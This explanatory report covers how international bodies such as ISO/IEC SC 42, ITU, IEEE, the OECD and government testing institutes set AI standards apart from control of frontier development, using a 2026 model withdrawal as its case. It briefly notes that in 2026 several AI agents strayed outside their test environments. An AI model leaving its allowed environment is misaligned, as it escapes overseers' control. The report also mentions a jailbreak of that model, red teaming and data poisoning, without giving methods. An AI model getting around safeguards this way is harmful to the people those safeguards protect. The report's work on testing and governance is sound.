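# International AI Standard-Setting Bodies and Their Separation from Control of AI Development

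## Standards, regulation and control over AI development

A standard is an agreed, written specification that a product, test or process must meet. Several international organisations write standards for artificial intelligence, and in 2026 governments and AI companies proposed new bodies to set them. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The proposals differ on whether one organisation should both set and enforce the rules and control who builds frontier AI and how.

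The phrase "governing AI" covers several distinct jobs, and a body can hold one of them without the rest.

### Five functions

A standard-setting body is an organisation whose members draft and approve standards. The main technical standards organisations are ISO, IEC and ITU. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Regulation makes a requirement binding. A legislature or agency issues the rule, and an authority can inspect those it covers and penalise those who break it.

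Someone must also check, by test or audit, whether a particular product meets the standard. The manufacturer, a hired auditor or a government laboratory can do this check, which is called conformity assessment.

Verification means checking that a state or developer is keeping an agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive approach, bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) check that countries have adopted the right rules and sometimes that they enforce them. In the most intrusive, inspectors would visit large data centres, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. States are harder to persuade when the checks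 are more intrusive.

Development control is the power to decide who, if anyone, may build frontier AI and how. A company has this power over its own models. A government has it if it can license, cap or halt other people's work. A joint project, meaning an AI laboratory that several states own or run together, would have it because it would build the AI itself.

The US road safety agency, a public body, combines standard-setting, testing and regulation, while carmakers decide what to design. It crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé ran as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

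### One model from training to release

Claude Fable 5 illustrates who sets standards for, regulates and controls frontier AI. The American company Anthropic released it in June 2026. Fable shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Fable extra safeguards for general use and limited Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to selected partners.

Anthropic held every function during training. No US federal law required a licence to train the model. The company wrote and ran an automated test for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping a user with misuse, and reported a low level of such behaviour in its release announcement. It also ran an external benchmark and published the result in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release.

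Outsiders tested the model by invitation, including some customers with early access who ran their own trials. Two government offices, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models. CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. AISI has its own test environments. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its staff tested OpenAI's models on a practice corporate network with no deliberately planted way in.

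Neither AISI nor CAISI could have stopped Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and no federal official or frontier company has a legal duty to heed CAISI. Developers also decide whether to give either office access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same month, included tests by AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, alongside the company's own.

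Anthropic itself decided to release Fable. President Trump had just signed an executive order allowing the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary, as Gulf News noted in *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, as ITPro explained in *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, so it switched both models off for everyone.

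Export controls fitted the case poorly. They govern transfers across borders, whereas frontier models stay on servers in the United States and foreign customers reach them through the cloud, as Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The controls still worked within hours. Anthropic objected that other public models had similar weaknesses. The two sides had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to come off the market, so no test could settle the dispute.

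The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to a letter described in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The government had halted the model, but industry took up the missing standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic began developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, ITPro reported.

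| Step | Who wrote the test | Who ran it | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Outside testing | AISI, CAISI and customers, each for itself | The same | Anthropic |
| Release | No compulsory federal test | Nobody | Anthropic |
| Withdrawal | No agreed test | Amazon's researchers, who found the jailbreak | Commerce Department |
| Return | No agreed test | Commerce Department, with Anthropic | Commerce Department |

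US rules have stayed loose. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A legislature can cite a standard, as the EU does with harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The committee that drafted the standard has no power over anyone, but following its text becomes the easiest way to show that a product is legal.

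A buyer can also require suppliers to meet a standard in a contract. This binds only suppliers who want the sale, but a government or a large firm can lead a whole market to adopt the standard this way.

Trade law gives international standards a less direct influence on regulation. Members of the World Trade Organization have accepted its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which defines standards as voluntary and "technical regulations" as mandatory. If an international body publishes a standard for testing resistance to jailbreaks and a country then wants to make such a test compulsory, Article 2.4 requires the country to use the standard as a basis for its rule, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate aim. A rule that follows the standard and serves an aim such as safety or national security is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle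 to trade, unless a challenger rebuts that presumption. If the rule departs from the standard and could significantly affect trade, the country must notify other members in advance, consider their comments, and justify the rule to any member that asks. In urgent cases, it can wait to notify them until it adopts the rule. Article 5.4 similarly requires governments to base conformity assessment on international guides to testing and certification where suitable ones exist.

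It is uncertain how far the agreement applies to frontier AI. It covers products but not services, and most people use frontier models as online services. It also excludes specifications that governments write for their own purchases, which fall under a separate procurement agreement. The agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A standard from a small group of frontier AI states might therefore carry less weight in a trade dispute than one from an open organisation, even if the group had more expertise.

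States can also tie market access to compliance. Ho and colleagues note that states bar flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, and suggest that states might restrict AI imports from countries that an international body had not certified. Self-interest is sometimes enough. Many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, adopt its standards because they see an advantage in it. In all these cases someone other than the standard-setting body makes the standards effective, so the body need not control development for its standards to matter.

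### Three kinds of separation

Standard-setting and control over AI development can be held by different organisations (a separated design) or by the same one (a combined design). Control over development takes several forms, and calling a standard-setting body "independent" can mean that it is independent of any one of them.

The most familiar kind of separation is from the companies that build AI. It is meant to prevent capture, in which a standard-setter comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members, lacks this separation by design, and so does the jailbreak framework. However, companies can fund a body without controlling it. The researcher Rumman Chowdhury has proposed a global body that AI companies would fund without conditions and that could still make decisions binding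 on them, including halting a model's use.

If states built frontier AI together, it would matter that the standards body was separate from the joint project. The project's laboratory might have no shareholders, but its managers would still have budgets and deadlines to meet, and their reputations would depend on the model. If the laboratory also wrote the safety standard, it would be setting the criteria for judging its own model.

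Separating standard-setters from an authority that licenses or halts AI development is a question of power more than profit, because it concerns whether the people who write a threshold should also decide who has passed it. An agency of civil servants with no ties to industry would be fully separate from the companies, but if it both wrote standards and issued training licences, it would still combine the two roles.

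An organisation chart may not show which bodies are separate in practice. CAISI and the officials who imposed the export controls belong to the same department, yet Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision. By November 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money.

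### Two maps of what can be combined

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from universities and AI companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, list eight functions that international institutions might perform. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They group these functions into four model institutions.

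A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and support their use, and might monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them. An AI Safety Project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would bring together researchers and computing power for technical safety work.

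This grouping places standards and frontier development in different institutions, which separates the standard-setter from any joint project but not from a licensing authority. The paper's definition of monitoring includes issuing licences, and its summary table assigns monitoring and control of inputs to the same organisation as standards. The paper considers merging the Commission with the Safety Project, and the Collaborative with safety research. It does not propose merging the Governance Organization with the Collaborative, though it suggests that access to the Collaborative's technology could reward countries for accepting the rules. The grouping is tentative, and the paper does not claim it is the best one.

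*International AI Institutions*, a review by the Institute for Law and AI, sorts forty-nine proposals for new bodies into seven models.

| Model | Task | Familiar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish shared facts | IPCC |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring states to agree on a response | OECD, G7, G20 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules, sometimes certify them | ICAO, International Maritime Organization |
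| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent dangerous production or spread | IAEA |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of shocks and manage them | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pursue a common technical goal | CERN, the fusion project ITER |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Share a technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

ISO, IEC and ITU fall under norm-setting, which is separate from enforcement. Enforcement tools include moratoria, licensing, export-control lists and verification. The Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues describe falls under both coordination and enforcement because it would write standards and might also enforce them.

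The review also sketches four hybrids for further study. One is an "integrated regulator" that combines policy coordination with monitoring and verification. Another is a centralised control body that combines non-proliferation and export controls with control over access. None of the four combines rule-making with a joint laboratory. A few proposals within the joint research model do combine the two, giving one international project a monopoly on advanced AI and barring everyone else from building it. Their precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. The review found most of the proposals vague about the specific attributes such an institution would need.

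## The technical standards organisations: who votes and what they have produced

ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE (a professional association of engineers) and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (the AI committee of two European standards organisations) write AI standards, but they do not build frontier models or license the companies that do. None of them could have kept Claude Fable 5 off the market or brought it back. Each has a procedure for agreeing on a text, and the details of that procedure affect whose views the text reflects.

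The technical standards organisations have produced many standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. It describes firms that do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

| Organisation | Who may join | Who votes | Who pays |
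|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, through their committee SC 42 | National standards bodies | National bodies, one vote per country | National bodies, plus whoever funds the experts' time and travel |
| ITU, through its standards arm ITU-T | States, with companies and universities as non-voting members | States, though most technical texts pass by consensus | States' contributions and members' fees |
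| IEEE | Individuals and organisations | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Members and participants, through fees |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | National bodies | National bodies, with some EU money |

### SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. In 2017 they created SC 42 as a subcommittee of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. According to ISO, SC 42's mandate is to develop AI standards and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Committees on nuclear plant controls, medical equipment and lifts can read its documents. Its work ranges from basic concepts and data to trustworthiness and applications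 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the number of participating members as 48. ISO now lists 59 standards from the committee that contribute to the UN's development goals.

Only national bodies can join, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can. Each national body chooses whether to be a participating member or an observer. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. Observers receive documents and may comment and attend meetings. A company's engineers can take part if a national body appoints them to a working group, which does the drafting. They act there in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the country that appointed them.

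Under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the two organisations' joint rulebook, each country has one vote. The United States, home to several frontier developers, therefore has the same voting power as a country with none. A developer that wants to influence the result has to persuade national bodies, beginning with its own, and these bodies are supposed to consider all the relevant interests in their countries.

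International organisations can also become liaisons, which contribute but cannot vote. SC 42 has 26 liaisons in category A, which may propose new standards and appoint experts, and three in category C, which participate only in working groups. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation are in category A, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law is in category C. Other liaisons include trade associations such as MedTech Europe, public bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and ITU and IEEE.

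Money affects who shapes a standard, although nobody buys votes. National bodies' dues cover most of the costs of the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva. The Directives also count experts' travel and working time as part of a standard's cost, but the Geneva offices do not pay for these. An organisation that can spare an engineer for several years is better placed to shape a draft than one that cannot, whatever the formal rules on access.

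### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC recently rewrote their procedure. A new edition of the Directives took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced, among other things, a separate supplement for JTC 1, as Rossi (2026) told ISO's members in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. The new edition also tightened the deadlines.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
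|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee explores an idea | 24 months to become a proposal |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
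| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The Geneva office corrects and publishes | 6 weeks |

Suppose a national body proposes a standard for testing how well models resist jailbreaks, and the ballot runs from 4 January to 29 March 2027. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and at least five of those supporters commit experts to the work. Four are enough in a committee with 16 or fewer participating members. A no vote counts only if the country gives a reason.

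A working group then writes the draft. The committee circulates it for comment and revises it, repeating these steps if necessary, until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition, and they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. If the chair doubts that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can decide.

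The draft next goes to every national body, including those that never joined SC 42, for the enquiry vote. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and the chair sends it to either another enquiry vote or the final vote. After the final vote nobody may make technical changes, so remaining objections wait for the next review of the standard.

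With default timings and one round of comments, the voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. This could fall to 20 weeks of voting if the chair shortened the proposal ballot and skipped the committee stage, and the enquiry draft needed no technical changes. Most of the time taken to develop a standard goes on drafting and settling comments.

The new rules limit how long that can take. The jailbreak project would have until about the end of March 2030, 36 months after its acceptance, to reach the approval stage. If it had not reached the enquiry stage six months before that deadline, the Geneva office would cancel it automatically. The committee could ask for one extension of up to 12 months. An idea can also spend 24 months in the preliminary stage, so a standard could take about six years to reach its final vote without breaking a rule. Time spent comparing test results between laboratories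 does not count towards the limit.

### Counting the votes

At both the enquiry and approval stages, at least two-thirds of participating members' votes must be in favour of a draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions do not count towards either figure.

Suppose 30 countries, all participating members, vote on the jailbreak standard, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft has 70% support and passes the first test, but it fails because the votes against make up 30% of the total, above the limit of a quarter. If six observers had also voted yes, support would still have been 70%, since that figure counts only participating members. The votes against would have fallen to 9 of 36, exactly 25%, and the draft would have passed.

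| Votes cast | Yes, among participating members | No, among all voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 yes and 9 no, all from participating members | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| The same, plus 6 yes from observers | 70% | 25% | Passes |
| 21 yes and 9 no, but 2 of the noes carry no technical comments | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| 24 yes and 6 no from participating members, plus 3 no from observers | 80% | 27% | Fails |

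In the third row, two no votes are dropped because a no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. That leaves 21 yes votes and 7 no votes, so the draft narrowly passes. The result would be the same if the two countries had abstained. A country that objects to a safety standard on political grounds therefore still has to make its case in technical terms.

As the last row shows, countries that took no part in the drafting can block a text that four-fifths of the participating members support. They need not be observers, because every national body may vote at these two stages. Blocking a draft in SC 42 would still take a sizeable group. If all 48 participating members voted and nobody else did, 12 votes against would be exactly a quarter and the draft would pass, so it would take 13 to block it.

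A committee can also publish a Technical Specification, which is less than a full International Standard and is meant for subjects still under development. It needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, with no limit on votes against. The Directives allow a committee to recirculate a failed draft as a Technical Specification, and the 21 to 9 vote that defeated the International Standard would be enough to approve the same text in this form. A Technical Specification can still contain requirements that a company must meet to claim conformity.

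SC 42 can meet urgent market needs faster than its full procedure would allow by issuing a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority of participating members, or 16 votes out of 30. The committee can write the specification itself or adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. If it adopts an outside document, the chair can open the ballot directly. A jailbreak test published by AI companies could therefore become an ISO and IEC document after a single eight-week vote, provided it did not conflict with an existing International Standard.

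Close votes may be uncommon, at least on internal business. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions that SC 42 adopted at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, all unanimously unless otherwise noted. These were committee decisions, such as supporting a joint working group with ISO's conformity assessment committee. National bodies vote on standards separately.

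### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality, so it applies to how an organisation runs its affairs. An outside auditor can certify a company against it.

The company has to adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, and choose controls to address them. An annex lists controls to consider, for areas such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the company must justify leaving any out. It then has to monitor the results, carry out internal audits and correct failures.

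A careless developer, such as one with no record of who approved a model or no process for handling reports of harm, would struggle to get a certificate. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the standard, a developer that finds its new model can break into well-defended corporate networks should assess that risk, decide how to treat it and keep a record. The standard contains no test for hacking ability, no level of ability at which release must stop and no rule on when to halt training, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both keep their certificates.

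Nor would a certificate have settled the dispute over the Fable jailbreak.

### A standard for testing generative AI

A more recent project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, deals with testing models themselves. It is to cover "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, meaning generative AI that answers written prompts with written text. Singapore proposed it, and it was on the agenda when SC 42 met there from 20 to 24 April 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) described it as the first international standard of its kind and said more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were expected at the meeting.

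The document is still some way from publication. The ballot on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page gives 12 September 2025 as the start of work. In June 2026, two months after the Singapore meeting, ISO listed the document as an approved work item at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage, with a working group draft in hand. Because it is a Technical Specification, it will need approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and the one-quarter limit on negative votes will not apply.

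The remaining steps could be short. According to its cover, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview of AI testing in the same series, had its final vote from 9 June to 4 August 2025. That is the standard eight weeks for a Technical Specification. If the 36 months allowed for 42119-8 began in September 2025, the project has until September 2028 to reach the same point. Only International Standards can have the extra year.

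BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* reproduces the proposal's reasons for the project: methods for assessing generative AI are fragmented, and model developers are among those asking for a common approach. The document would cover red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful or faulty behaviour, and benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria fixed in advance. It would also explain how to interpret and document the results. The proposal draws on the practice of government AI safety institutes, including joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. In this case SC 42 is mostly writing down what developers and governments already do.

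Developers' system cards often cite red teaming, and a common method would make them easier to compare. But under the proposal, the document would set objectives and not quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One tester could try fifty prompts and another fifty thousand, and both could argue that they had met the objective.

The scope is narrow for frontier AI too. The proposal excludes attacks other than prompts, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. It also covers only text-to-text systems, while models now act as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models on a practice corporate network, the models' actions were what mattered, and a standard for judging written answers has limited use in assessing those.

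### ITU's work on agents

ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, has moved more directly towards work on AI agents. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. Its standards arm, ITU-T, divides its work among study groups and calls its standards Recommendations. Much of its AI work concerns networks. For example, Y.3172, an early Recommendation from 2019, sets out an architecture for machine learning in networks.

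Study Group 17, which writes ITU's security standards, increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* They cover how an agent proves its identity and what it is allowed to do, as well as monitoring its behaviour, keeping records for auditors and suspending it. In July 2026 ITU also launched a focus group, backed by 54 governments, on trust and identity for people and agents. The focus group's specifications feed into Study Group 17's work.

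A work item is a project, not a finished standard, so these figures mainly measure activity. The subject is still well chosen, because better identity standards might have spared Anthropic from switching off Fable and Mythos for everybody in June. Several agents also strayed outside their test environments in 2026, and a shared method of recording and suspending such agents would be useful whoever had built them. As Biometric Update points out, governments would still have to decide who must adopt the standards and what happens to those who do not.

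Developing countries have a larger presence in ITU than in frontier AI. Of the 42 state delegations at the study group's June meeting, 29 came from World Bank client countries, including 17 from sub-Saharan Africa. ITU-T therefore has a good claim to be international, but its delegates may not know frontier models well, since most come from countries where nobody builds one.

ITU also works with ISO and IEC on standards for showing whether images, sound and video are authentic. By mid-2025 the collaboration had mapped existing standards and the gaps between them, and written guidance for policymakers. A database launched at ITU's Geneva summit that year brings together AI standards from the three organisations, as well as from IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

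### IEEE, where companies can vote

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has no national delegations. Some of its projects are open to individuals. In others, companies and other organisations take part directly with one vote each, so a developer can cast its own vote, which it cannot do in SC 42. A draft normally needs replies from 75% of the voting group and approval from 75% of those who vote yes or no.

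IEEE's best-known AI work concerns ethics in engineering. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes a process for identifying ethical concerns while designing a system and turning them into requirements. IEEE 7001, also from 2021, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so that a buyer can specify one. Like ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE 7000 gives engineers a documented process but sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

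### Europe's late standards

JTC 21 has the most direct link to law. It was set up in 2021 by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's report. In 2023 the European Commission asked the two organisations for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. These are meant to become harmonised standards for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or medical devices. The EU relies on a separate code of practice for general-purpose models.

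JTC 21 missed the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025. This left companies without the standards meant to show them how to comply with the Act, and most of its requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed to delay those requirements. The requirements would apply once standards or other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

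The proposal would postpone the requirements by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by up to a year for AI built into products, since the Act had already given those systems until August 2027. JTC 21 has no authority over the Act's timetable, but its lateness gave the Commission a reason to change it. When a legislature relies on an outside body for technical detail, that body's delays can delay the law. Companies that want more time might benefit from slow drafting, although JTC 21's missed deadline is not evidence that anyone slowed it down on purpose.

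### Who leads the committees

American organisations hold the main posts in SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab is SC 42's chair until the end of 2027. ANSI's nominee Laura Lindsay will chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029, according to ISO's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

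Chairs and secretariats must set aside their national positions, and a chair has no vote, but both still have influence. The secretariat prepares committee drafts and proposes how to handle comments. The chair judges whether there is consensus and, after an enquiry vote, chooses what happens to the draft from the options the rules allow. If two participating members disagree with that decision, they can force a discussion at a meeting, and national bodies can appeal. The new Directives encourage secretariats to look for chairs outside their own country.

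China's strength is in leading individual projects. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a story in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that the country leads work on 29 foundational AI standards in ISO and IEC and is coordinating work on 49 more for particular industries. A deputy director at China's market regulator gave the figures and said the regulator had organised leading companies and research institutes to head the foundational projects. The figures cover ISO and IEC generally, so they do not give China's share of SC 42's work.

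ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024), one of the Chinese-led standards, covers data quality. A Chinese standards official said that EU institutions had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. If so, a standard drafted under Chinese leadership is already influencing how Europe checks AI systems, although a technical reference has much less standing than a harmonised standard.

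Leading a project brings influence over the first draft and the discussion of changes to it, but no extra votes. A Chinese-led draft has to pass the same two tests as any other. Influence inside a national delegation is harder to trace. The published result shows that Germany or Japan voted yes, but not whether the experts who settled the national position work for AI developers, universities or consumer groups.

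## Intergovernmental bodies that set or shape AI standards

Governments also work on AI rules through bodies whose members are governments. Among these, ITU writes technical standards, the OECD and the G7 issue principles, and a UN panel reports evidence. A network of government testing institutes writes guidance that comes close to a technical standard. The newest body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, has a mandate to align technical standards but has not yet published any.

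None of these bodies builds frontier AI or licenses the companies that do. They also can't order developers to do anything, so they can influence them only through other actors.

| Body | Members | What it produces | How it can affect a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | Principles and definitions | Governments copy its wording into law |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven states and the EU | A code of conduct | Companies volunteer to report on how they follow it |
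| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and testing guidance | Members' institutes test models, mostly by invitation |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports of evidence | Governments and the public read its findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Discussion | Governments may change their policies |
| WAICO | 38 signatory states | Nothing yet | Member governments may act on its decisions |

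### The OECD and the Hiroshima code

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are a Recommendation, a political commitment without legal force. Under the OECD's founding convention, all members must agree to a Recommendation, although a member can abstain without blocking it. Non-members can also adhere, as Brazil and Argentina have.

The Principles set five aims: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Since 2024 the safety principle has also called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Under this principle, a developer should be able to stop an agent that strays outside its test environment. The Principles don't specify how quickly, who should be able to give the order, or how an auditor would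 test the mechanism, so a technical standard would have to.

The OECD's definition of an AI system may have had more practical effect than the aims. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words, so the OECD's non-binding definition helps determine which software the Act covers. The G20, which includes China and Russia, also adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

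States that want binding principles can write a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, although Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote that August that no one had. The convention places duties on governments and affects companies only through the measures that governments take to comply.

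In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 published the Hiroshima code, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 asks these developers to look for risks before and after release, let outsiders test their systems, report capabilities and limitations publicly, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under the tenth action, developers should also help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate, which leaves the detailed specifications to bodies such as SC 42. The G7 works by agreement among its members and has no founding treaty or permanent staff.

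The OECD launched the code's reporting framework in February 2025 and runs it. Participating companies answer a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. Topics include how companies evaluate risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to file reports.

A common questionnaire makes it easier to compare developers and notice what one of them has left out. But each company writes its own answers, and no inspector checks them. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, officials could at most have learned in advance from a report when Anthropic would withdraw a model, since the code sets no threshold of its own.

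### The network of testing institutes

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI belong to an international network of government offices that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

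The network's name no longer includes the word "safety", and its work now concentrates on the science of measurement. AISI says the network's purpose is to "build internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating advanced AI capabilities". The network has no treaty, and its members have published neither a voting rule nor a common budget. Each institute relies on the money and powers its own government gives it, so AISI and CAISI have to ask developers for access. The European Commission, whose AI Office takes part for the EU, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, but those powers come from the AI Act and the Commission would keep them if it left the network.

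The members have run joint tests to find out why institutes get different results. Small choices can change a score a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will see it succeed 10% of the time, while one that allows ten will see at least one success about 65% of the time. Both results are correct, but a minister comparing them might think they described different models.

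The first joint test took place in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The same three countries led the third, which the network published in July 2025. It tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

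AISI names every member except the United States, nine of the ten, as participants in the third exercise. The United States, where most of the leading frontier developers are based, is also not named in the Australian account of the second exercise. A common testing method will have less effect on those developers if their own government's institute, CAISI, has not helped develop it, although CAISI could still adopt the results.

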